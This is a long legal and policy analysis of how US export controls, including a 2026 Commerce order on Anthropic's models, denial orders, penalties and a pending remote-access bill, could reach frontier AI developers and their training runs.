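None of this affects an ordinary customer, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce clearly meant the June letter to restrict more than access to the weights. The letter required licenses only for exports of the models, so a strict reader might have concluded that Anthropic could keep serving the whole world if it kept the weights away from foreigners, but Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties by acting on that reading. On June 26, Axios reported, Commerce exempted named customers from the license requirement, which would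 have been pointless if online access had never needed a license. In a June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required", but he did not concede that Anthropic had never needed one.

### Access to the running model

The government's argument for controlling access to models begins with the law's purpose. ECRA directs the President to protect American advances by "prohibiting unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons", whether in the United States or abroad. A foreign spy agency that can use a model remotely has gained much of what export controls are supposed to deny it, even if it never gets the weights.

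In a more technical argument, Commerce could argue that letting foreigners question a model releases its technology a little at a time, because of *distillation*. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. With enough answers, the rival can reproduce some of the original's abilities without its weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this, so it would be awkward for the company to call the risk imaginary.

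The existing regulations suggest that using a model is not an export. To treat use by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, Commerce has to show a release. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count, and potential access does not count. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this reasoning to Fable 5, whose users send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights, architecture or source code.

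The essay answers the distillation argument by comparing models to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from a compiled program to something like its source code, though the process is slow and difficult. BIS knows this and still exempts object code from the deemed export rule. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release of the model. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so the distillation argument would at most support restricting customers who send them in bulk, and the programmer in Toronto is unlikely to be one of them.

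For a foreigner abroad, Commerce can instead argue that somebody transmitted the item out of the country, but it would have to overcome its own past statements. BIS issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and all three remain on its website. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce has consistently held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions for years.

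Commerce could argue that the opinions were about ordinary software and did not consider a program that can find unknown flaws in a bank's computers. Such a program is more dangerous, but that does not mean the software crosses a border when someone abroad uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* describes what customers abroad receive as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Treasury does restrict some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia, but it acts under IEEPA, which covers transactions as well as exports, and ECRA has no equivalent language.

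Anthropic's side has weak arguments too. The EAR have an exemption for software that a company has made widely available, and the Harvard essay calls this a "plausible out" for Fable 5, which anyone could use. But Anthropic had published only a way to query the model, so the exemption fits models with open weights much better.

Under the current text, Commerce would probably lose if it argued that all use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face but thought it "far from clear" that remote use was covered.

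### Outputs as technology

A model's answer leaves the server, and if it contains controlled technical information, the user has received that information. This is Commerce's best argument for applying export controls to customers.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law defines technology by its content, so a design for a controlled radar part is technology whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. For a closed model, in the article's view, that is most plausibly the developer, who decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even if a user jailbroke the model.

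The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers made this case in Just Security, worked with an expert on weapons export rules to test public models from four American developers. In response to straightforward questions alone, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled weapons data in at least one category. The tests did not measure how often this happens, and nobody checked the answers by building anything from them. The tests also concerned the State Department's weapons rules, which differ from the EAR.

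Developers can reply that models mostly repeat public information, which is exempt. The Just Security article accepts this for many answers but not all. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one person does not publish it.

The outputs argument is a good basis for controlling some answers, but it does not support the June order well. Most of what people ask a model for, such as help with a contract or a broken spreadsheet, has nothing to do with any controlled item. License requirements also depend on the destination, so a controlled answer might need a license for Russia but not for Canada. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, everywhere, and did not mention outputs or identify the controlled items they might help someone build or use.

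Commerce would have to justify the wider ban as a precaution. If a model's safeguards fail, nobody can know in advance which conversation will produce working attack code, so the only sure way to prevent that export is to block every conversation. Rozenshtein thinks the blanket ban needs this argument, which depends on how good Anthropic's filters were, the fact the two sides disputed. The argument also shares a weakness with the distillation argument, because an answer that a model might give someday is only potential access to technology.

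### The bill to control remote access

Five months before the June order, the House passed a bill to give Commerce the power it later claimed to have. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the President's authority under ECRA, which already covers exports and Americans' support for weapons and intelligence work. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. If the Secretary determined that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, Commerce could write rules, require licenses and send is-informed letters about access. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any rules it was planning.

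The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). It went to the Senate Banking Committee. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, still described it as a proposal on June 25, and it appears not to have moved since. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January. An earlier version also stalled in the Senate Banking Committee, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act*.

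During the House debate, the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, said that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. No one argued that Commerce already had the power, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown interprets the bill as Congress's judgment that Commerce needs new authority.

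A judge might give this little weight. Courts are wary of using a bill that has not passed to interpret an older law, since legislators sometimes write bills to settle doubt about what the law already covers. The sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies renting American chips. But Commerce's conduct supports their view of the law. BIS restricted rented computing in November 2026 by requiring licenses to export chips to certain data centers. It did not treat the rental itself as an export, although that would have been simpler if the theory behind the June order were sound.

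The bill could affect training more than its supporters suggested. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that it concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text covers any "foreign person", even one in the United States, and any item under American jurisdiction. A Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who logs in to a training cluster in Texas is using an item over a network from another location. If the Secretary found a serious risk, Commerce could require a license for that engineer to use the chips, even if all the code on them was public, while American engineers could still log in without one.

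### Legion's lawsuit

The only known challenge to the June order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose company had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. In its complaint, as quoted by The Next Web, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the case.

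According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. It also argued that the models were protected informational materials. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement during the case.

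Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week later, and Legion dropped the suit in July. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court did not rule on that question.

Legion might have been able to continue the case. Courts usually dismiss a suit as moot once the government withdraws the action that caused it, unless the government is reasonably likely to repeat it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over State Department export controls because it saw no reasonable expectation of repetition. Legion could have pointed out that Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. But it had its model back, and a small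 company had little reason to pay for a test case. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s ended in much the same way.

### What a court could still decide

A future challenger would face a harder obstacle than timing, because section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts Commerce's functions under ECRA from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, with a few exceptions such as civil penalty cases. The exemption covers the general duty to publish proposed rules and take comments, as well as the provisions under which people normally sue an agency for acting arbitrarily, ignoring evidence or exceeding its authority. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act was therefore probably its weakest.

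When Anthropic sued the Defense Department in a separate dispute over being designated a supply-chain risk, the government had to produce the record behind its decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called that record "slim." A company challenging an export letter might never see such a record, so thin evidence of a military-intelligence risk could go unexamined.

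Despite the exemption, courts can still hear constitutional claims, including free-speech claims like those in the encryption cases. They can also stop an official from acting entirely outside a statute, although judges reserve that remedy for clear violations. Skipping the process in section 4817 might well count as one. The exemption removes the comment period that general law requires, but section 4817 requires its own.

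Whether use is an export would be a closer question in such a case, because a judge could doubt Commerce's reading without finding it clearly wrong. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. But it based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government could argue that the decision does not apply to ECRA.

A company could get a fuller hearing by disobeying, because the government would have to prove a violation to penalize it, and the company could argue that it had exported nothing. Few companies would choose to test a legal theory this way, so developers can end up following Commerce's reading for years without a court accepting it. Kessler seemed to be counting on this when he told the House, as S&P Global reported, that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers that do not follow the government's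 voluntary process for reviewing new models.

### What each reading means for training

| What counts as the export | Who would need licenses | Effect on a company training its own model |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and recipients of a copy abroad | Work on the model itself is interrupted |
| Use of the running model | Foreign customers, and foreign staff who use it as a tool | Revenue falls and research slows |
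| Particular outputs | Foreign users who receive controlled technical information | Filtering and monitoring cost more |

The license would formally be the company's to obtain in each case, and American staff would need none.

Commerce's legal position is strongest when it treats access to a model's weights as the export, and this reading also harms training most directly. The people building a model load, adjust and repair its weights, and a court would probably uphold a license requirement for the foreigners among them if Commerce followed the right procedure. A control limited to weights would not affect the public's access to models, so it would cause much less outcry than the June order did.

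A control on the use of a model has a weaker legal basis and would limit training mainly by reducing the company's income. It would also take research tools away from foreign staff, as the June order did.

Treating a model's outputs as exports could cause trouble inside a laboratory well before the model is released. Just Security notes that internal models may be more capable than public ones and may lack their safeguards, so a foreign researcher could receive controlled information simply by testing one. The company could handle this with a technology control plan that includes logging what staff ask the models. Researchers who study whether a model can help build weapons would have the most difficulty, because their job is to get it to produce the answers that need a license.

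## Denial orders, fines and criminal penalties

A developer that defied an export order like the one of June 2026 and then lost in court could owe billions of dollars, and its executives could go to prison. The Commerce Department could also ban the company from exporting before any court ruled, as it has done to other American firms.

### What the statute allows

ECRA's *Penalties* provision, Section 4819 in the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who violates the Act, the EAR, a license or an order, and to anyone who helps. Doing either willfully is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

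Civil fines do not require a willful violation. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and the eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* lists it as $374,474 from January 2025. The White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts in 2026 because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data needed to adjust them (Vought 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

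A company facing a civil fine has a right to a formal agency hearing first. If the company is criminally convicted, the Secretary of Commerce may also bar it from exporting for up to ten years and extend the bar to its affiliates.

Anyone convicted of violating an export control also forfeits the gross proceeds of the violation, any technology exported illegally, and any property used "in any manner, to commit or facilitate the violation". If an AI company sold foreigners access to a model without a required license, that property could include the servers that ran the model. This is one of the few ways the government could use export law to take chips away from an American developer. But prosecutors would first have to prove that the company broke the law willfully, which would be difficult if it had acted on a reasonable legal opinion that access was not an export.

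### A billion dollars of unlicensed sales

Suppose a company sells foreigners $1 billion of access to a model after Commerce has told it to get a license, and a court agrees that the access was an export. The maximum civil fine depends on how many sales make up the total:

| How the company earned $1 billion | Maximum fine per sale | Maximum fine in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 contracts of $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion |
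| 10,000 contracts of $100,000 | $374,474 | $3.7 billion |
| 4 million subscriptions of $250 | $374,474 | $1.5 trillion |

The fixed sum is more than twice the price of any sale under $187,237, so a consumer business faces a far higher theoretical maximum penalty than one with a few large clients. No company could pay $1.5 trillion, and BIS might not count each subscription as a separate violation. In a criminal case, the company would also forfeit the whole $1 billion, not just its profit.

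The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal shipments, but actual fines can be much smaller. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei, when the maximum was about $2.2 billion. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million in civil and criminal penalties for selling chip design tools to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay the maximum, about $252 million, for sending chipmaking machines through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

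A leading AI developer could probably pay any of these fines and continue training. A ban on exporting would be harder to absorb.

### Temporary denial orders

BIS can impose such a ban before any hearing, through a *temporary denial order*. Its investigators ask the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement, who is also part of BIS, to sign the order. Under the eCFR's *Temporary denials*, they must show that it is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation".

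A violation can be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so BIS does not need to know when it will happen. BIS can rely on past conduct that was "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again, rather than technical or negligent".

A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days. The Assistant Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 180 days each time or up to a year if there is a pattern of repeated violations. A company can oppose a renewal in writing and ask for a hearing, but it can't do either before the first order takes effect.

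The company may appeal the order at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An administrative law judge, who normally holds no hearing, has ten working days to make a recommendation. The Under Secretary who heads BIS then has five working days to accept, change or reject it.

These rules make it risky to disobey an is-informed letter to test its legality in court. If a developer received a letter about its model and openly kept serving foreigners, BIS could call further violations likely and issue a denial order that day. The company could object that access is not an export, but the first officials to rule on that objection would be ones who had already decided that it is.

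### What the standard wording forbids

BIS publishes a standard text for denial orders in its *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. The named company may not "participate in any way in any transaction involving" an item "exported or to be exported from the United States", or in "any other activity subject to the EAR". The ban covers buying, selling, storing or financing such items, and benefiting from any such transaction. The company also may not use license exceptions, so it cannot make even the exports that ordinarily need no license.

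Other people may not export anything subject to the EAR to the company, help it acquire items that have left or will leave the United States, or repair such items for it. They also may not obtain an item from the company in the United States if they have reason to know that someone will export it.

The wording leaves purely domestic business alone. For an American AI company, it would probably work out like this:

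| Act | Under the standard order |
|---|---|
| The company trains a model on chips it already has in Texas | Allowed |
| It sells Americans a service for use at home | Allowed |
| It sends unpublished training code to its London office | Forbidden, even if no license was needed before |
| A researcher on a work visa reads that code in California | Probably forbidden, as a deemed export |
| A supplier delivers chips made and packaged in Taiwan to Texas | Apparently allowed |
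| A supplier delivers chips made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan to Texas | Doubtful |

The last two rows differ because of the words "has been or will be exported from the United States". Read literally, those words exclude a chip made entirely in Taiwan but cover one from the Arizona plant, because its wafer was exported to Taiwan for packaging. Nobody could then help the denied company acquire the Arizona chip. A server built in Mexico with American parts raises the same problem. BIS might not enforce the order that way, but a supplier would want to ask first.

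Every item in the United States is subject to the EAR, so the government could try to read the order more broadly and call training on a chip in Texas an "activity subject to the EAR". That reading would also bar the company from using its own photocopier, and it would make the order's many references to exports pointless. The government has a better argument in the regulation behind the standard text, which describes denial orders as restricting "access by named persons to items subject to the EAR". But when the same regulation lets BIS depart from the standard text, it describes the alternative as "narrower in scope".

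Suppliers may stop dealing with a denied company even where the order allows it. ECTI's *How Export Regulations Impact Domestic Activities* (2023), a guide from a firm that trains exporters, argues that even small companies that never export should check their customers against the government's lists. A supplier that finds a customer on one of these lists may refuse the sale rather than pay a lawyer to work out whether it is legal.

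### ZTE

The best-known denial order was against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. In March 2017 ZTE admitted to 380 violations. It had built networks in Iran with American equipment, shipped more equipment to North Korea and misled investigators. It agreed to civil and criminal penalties of $1.19 billion, part of which the government suspended. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement.

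A year later, on March 6, 2018, ZTE told BIS that it had lied in two letters about disciplining 39 employees involved in the scheme. ZTE had paid them bonuses instead, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018). BIS gave ZTE a chance to respond, then activated the denial order on April 15. The order was to last until March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018).

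American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, JD Supra reported, and all of them had to stop supplying ZTE. On May 9, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (quoted in Meyer 2018, *One of the World’s Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*).

President Trump intervened four days later. He wrote that he and China's president were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast", because China was losing too many jobs. Thompson Hine (2018), a law firm, says Trump acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials.

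In June ZTE signed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, which required it to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. The government could take the escrowed money if ZTE broke the terms over the next ten years. ZTE had to replace its board and dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or higher within 30 days. It also had to pay for a compliance coordinator, chosen by BIS, with at least six staff and access to ZTE's records. BIS lifted the ban on July 13, 89 days after imposing it, and suspended a new ten-year denial order that it could activate after any further violation.

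ZTE was unusually vulnerable to a denial order because every part it bought from the United States was an export. An American AI company gets its electricity, many of its staff and most of its services inside the United States, so an order would be unlikely to shut it down in 24 days.

The settlement is a closer parallel. BIS had no general power to choose ZTE's directors, but ZTE agreed to replace them all to get the ban lifted. An AI company that badly needed to export again might agree to limits on training that BIS could not have ordered.

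### Three manufacturers in North Carolina

BIS also uses denial orders against American companies. In June 2022 it issued one against Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and U.S. Prototype, which shared a rented mailbox in Wilmington, North Carolina. The firms took orders for custom parts from American customers and sent the drawings to factories in China, which made the parts.

One customer ordered pieces of a prototype satellite from Quicksilver in July 2017 and supplied about a dozen drawings. A Quicksilver employee had signed an agreement to obey the export laws. The parts arrived the next month in a package with a Chinese return address. An American aerospace company reported the matter to BIS in early 2020. Investigators then found that Quicksilver had sent drawings for submersible vessels to China, and that Rapid Cut had sent drawings for equipment used to test rockets. None of the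 firms had a license.

The order, published in the Federal Register, found that a violation was "imminent in degree of likelihood". The latest export it described took place 13 months earlier. Matthew Axelrod, the Assistant Secretary, signed the order without a hearing. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export* (2022), he said the firms "may have saved a few bucks" at the expense of American military technology.

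The firms could still work for American customers, but they could no longer send any drawing to China, even one for an ordinary bracket. BIS soon suspected them of getting around the ban. Someone using a Rapid Cut email address had told customers to cancel their orders and place them with a Chinese company instead. The firms replied that this person worked for the Chinese company, which paid Rapid Cut commissions.

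BIS renewed the order in December 2022 and again in 2023. According to its *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges*, the second renewal limited the ban to items on the Commerce Control List, partly because the firms had made a serious effort to report past violations. The firms could then resume sending drawings for ordinary parts to China.

The case establishes that BIS can use this procedure against companies in the United States. But the three firms were small, and sending a drawing to China is clearly an export. BIS would take a greater legal and political risk if it used the same procedure against a large AI developer for selling access to a model.

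### An AI company under a denial order

Suppose BIS issued a standard denial order against the company with 1,000 technical staff. Its 300 foreign researchers would probably have to stop working with unpublished code and other technology. The order would bar the company from applying for licenses for them, though the company could ask BIS for special permission. If BIS refused, then over 180 days the company would lose about 15 percent of its technical staff time for the year.

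The company could not send new weights or software to its data centers abroad. Outside technicians could not repair U.S.-origin equipment there, so those sites would gradually fail. If the company designed its own chips, it could not send a layout to Taiwan.

The effect on sales would depend on whether online access counts as an export. If the company accepted Commerce's view that it does, the company would have to turn away foreign customers, or all customers if it could not tell which ones were foreign.

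Suppose it earns $20 billion a year, $8 billion of that from foreigners. Serving customers costs 40 cents per dollar of revenue, and salaries and other fixed costs come to $3 billion. In billions of dollars a year:

| | No order | Foreign customers lost | All customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Cost of serving customers | 8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Salaries and other fixed costs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
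| Left for training | 9 | 4.2 | −3 |

If the company planned to spend $12 billion on training, it would need $3 billion from investors in a normal year and $7.8 billion in a year without foreign customers. With a single 180-day order, it would need about $5.4 billion. A company with patient investors could raise that much, or it could train a smaller model. These figures assume the company stops paying for chips it no longer needs to serve customers. If it kept them, it would have less money but more computing power for training.

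Losing every customer would be much worse. The company would then depend entirely on savings and investors, who might hesitate to put billions of dollars into a business that the government had just closed. But the order would not prevent the company from reopening to Americans once it could reliably check who they were.

BIS could write a narrower order that let foreign staff keep working, or one that covered only listed items, as it did in North Carolina. Since model weights are no longer on the Commerce Control List, an order limited to listed items might have little effect on the company's models, though it would still restrict shipments of advanced chips. BIS would also face pressure from hospitals and other businesses that relied on the company's models. ZTE got its ban lifted in three months even though American security officials objected.

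### The threat without an order

In his June letter, Lutnick warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties, and other developers could read about it in the press. In July, Representative Ami Bera of California asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward with a new model, and Kessler referred in his reply to the "tools at our disposal," S&P Global reported. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the President's June executive order. BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

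Trump had issued that executive order on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It called for a voluntary framework under which the National Security Agency would use a classified test to identify the most capable models. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else, and would work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the order did not define "trusted partner" or specify when everyone else could use the model.

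OpenAI was the next company to announce a major model, GPT-5.6, on June 26. It offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, 12 days after the announcement, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, although no published rule required OpenAI to get approval.

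The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the framework.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

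Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. He wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes Trump. In his view, the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He considers the framework voluntary "in name only" because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to write the rules and let companies go to court.

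The government's reply is in the executive order, which states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Just Security article agrees that the order creates no such requirement and adds that it could not create one, because it invokes no statute. The article predicts that courts would quickly block a mandatory system that had no statute behind it.

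The article also suggests that the leading companies have their own reasons to take part. A developer that helps write the rules can shape them in its favor. Government approval may also reassure customers and keep out smaller rivals. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, so fear of an export order may not fully explain its cooperation over GPT-5.6. Still, Altman's displeasure is good evidence that the company would not have chosen a limited launch on its own.

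"Voluntary" is legally accurate, because a developer that released a model without telling anyone would not violate the executive order. But BIS could send the developer a letter the next day, and it would then have to shut out foreign customers or risk the penalties. Conner's description better fits the choice facing a developer with foreign customers. In one respect, such a developer is worse off than an ordinary license applicant, because it can't look up the standard its model has to meet.

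Anthropic warned on June 12 that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" if it applied the same standard to every company, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. But OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the following months, so the threat has so far delayed releases but not ended them.

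Officials could use the same threat against a training run. Under the executive order, developers are expected to consult the government about models still "under development", so officials may hear of a model before its training is finished. They could point out how much of the company's revenue comes from abroad and ask it to pause. Export law would give them no authority over the run itself, but a company with billions of dollars in foreign sales might pause anyway. There is no public evidence that anyone in government has made such a request.

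## Which parts of a training run the controls reach

To force a pause, officials would have to cut off something the training run needs. The table shows how each control could affect an American company that trains its own model on chips in Texas. *Direct* means the control forbids some acts involving that part of the work, or requires a license for them. *Indirect* means it only makes the part scarcer or less profitable.

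| | Chip controls | 2025 weights rule | Rule on US persons | Licenses for foreign staff | June 2026 order | Denial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Indirect | No reach | No reach | No reach | No reach | Indirect |
| Staff | No reach | Direct | No reach | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Know-how | No reach | No reach | No reach | Direct | No reach | Direct |
| Stored weights | No reach | Direct | No reach | Direct | Direct | Direct |
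| Internal use | No reach | No reach | No reach | No reach | Direct | Direct |
| Release | No reach | Indirect | Direct | No reach | Direct | Direct |
| Revenue | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | No reach | Indirect | Indirect |

Some of these entries rest on assumptions that favor the government. Chip controls affect American data centers only if Commerce starts refusing licenses for steps in the supply chain abroad, which it has not done. The last two columns rely on Commerce's view that using a model is an export. If a court disagreed, the June order would no longer cover ordinary customers or foreign employees who only type questions into a model.

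Every *direct* entry depends on a foreign person or a foreign destination. None of the controls directly restricts the use of chips already installed in Texas or the electricity that runs them, although a criminal conviction could lead to forfeiture of the servers. The encryption rules of the 1990s had the same limit. They weakened the products most Americans used but never stopped anyone from writing strong encryption software.

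### A letter to every frontier developer

Suppose Commerce combines the strongest of these powers. It sends every frontier developer a letter requiring a license before any foreign person receives the weights or unpublished training know-how of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It refuses every application within a month and threatens denial orders against companies that disobey. The letter doesn't cover online use, and no court blocks it for six months.

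The company with 1,000 technical staff receives one of these letters. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Its 300 foreign staff are spread evenly across the work.
- Its chips are installed in the United States and paid for.
- It has 60 days left in a training run that normally loses 5 percent of its time to faults.
- It needs another 120 days to prepare its next run.
- It obeys the letter but does no more than the letter requires.

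On day 1 the company locks 300 people out of its code, its stored weights and many of its meetings. It can do this within hours because it already has records of its staff's immigration status. It also stops sending code to its London office. Its data centers abroad can keep running the models they have but can't receive new ones. The controls would disrupt a developer with a large overseas laboratory much more. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, and its British researchers couldn't receive anything new about the covered models from American colleagues.

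The run in Texas continues. American customers notice nothing, and foreign customers can still use the company's models on American servers.

By day 30 Commerce has refused all 300 applications. The foreign staff have moved to published research, products and experiments on small models. They can still give their results to American colleagues. But they have to choose their next experiments without knowing which ideas worked on the large model, because the Americans can't tell them.

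The company has good reason to keep employing these people. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing a job. Without it, anyone the company dismissed might have to leave almost at once.

If each fault takes twice as long to fix because fewer people are there to repair the run, the run loses 10 percent of its time instead of 5. Its 57 days of computing then take 63 days, and it finishes about three days late. A serious fault in one of the few parts that no remaining employee understands could add weeks.

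The next run is affected more. With 70 percent of its staff, the company needs 171 days to do 120 days of preparation. If models were already doing 26 percent of the work, the share Anthropic estimated for its own research in August, and they keep doing the same amount, the company needs 154 days. By day 180, the next run has therefore been going for 9 to 26 days instead of 60.

So after six months the company is five to seven weeks behind. Its exempt staff have finished one frontier model on installed American chips, tested it, offered it to customers and started another. The estimate overstates the delay because it leaves out the foreign researchers' small experiments. But it also assumes that employees are interchangeable, and the delay would be longer if the foreign staff included the few people whose judgment the others relied on.

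### If more of the staff were foreign

The result depends heavily on the number of foreign staff, so only that number varies in the next table. As in the earlier example, the training system has 40 essential parts, with two experts for each. The earlier date in each range assumes that models do part of the work.

| Foreign share of technical staff | Essential parts with no expert left | Next run begins |
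|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | None or one | Day 130 to 133 |
| 30 percent | Three or four | Day 154 to 171 |
| 50 percent | Ten | Day 190 to 240 |
| 70 percent | About 20 | Day 249 to 400 |

At 70 percent, the company would have no expert on half of its system. The current run could fail at the first serious fault, and the next might not start for a year. Commerce would have nearly halted training in practice without restricting any Americans.

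Some critics of the June order think the leading companies are already in this position. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 percent of technical staff in the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals bars most of the companies' engineers from their own models. But many foreign-born employees are not foreign persons under export law, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the figure.

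Visa data would be more useful, though the public figures are incomplete. Rahman reports that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That total leaves out people on other visas and may include some who have since left or received green cards. The figure suggests that an order would affect hundreds of people at Anthropic, but doesn't show what share of its technical staff they are.

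### If foreign sales stopped

The letter in the example does not restrict foreign sales. Suppose instead that Commerce declared that using the model online counts as a release of its weights, and the company cut off its foreign customers.

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), which reports figures from the company's filing for a stock market listing. Suppose the company in the earlier example, with $20 billion in annual revenue, earned the same share abroad. Under the same cost assumptions, losing its foreign customers would leave it $5 billion a year for training instead of $9 billion, a loss of about $2 billion over six months. If three-quarters of its revenue were foreign, losing those customers would leave it nothing for training, and it would depend entirely on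 savings and investors.

The loss would affect future runs more than the current one, for which the company already has the chips. The company might even save a little money at first. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that AI companies typically subsidize their most powerful models in the first weeks, so the government's shutdown of Fable 5 cut short an expensive subsidy. The greater risk, according to the article, is that business customers will spread their spending across more suppliers, which would limit revenue growth long after a ban ended.

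Cutting off only foreign customers could also be difficult. Eastmoney reports that about 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google. Those partners would have to check customers whom the developer may never have dealt with. If they couldn't check them quickly, Americans would lose access too, and the revenue loss would be much larger.

### If the company disobeyed, or did more than it had to

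A company that openly let its foreign researchers keep working could face a denial order within days. It would be worse off than if it had obeyed, because it would lose its other exports and its foreign staff still couldn't lawfully see the code. But the standard denial order would not bar the exempt staff from continuing the run.

The company could try to avoid the letter's restrictions by publishing its weights, since the EAR do not cover published technology. Commerce would then have made the problem much worse, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A company would be unlikely to give away an asset worth billions of dollars to get around a staffing restriction, though it might if it were failing or already made its money in other ways.

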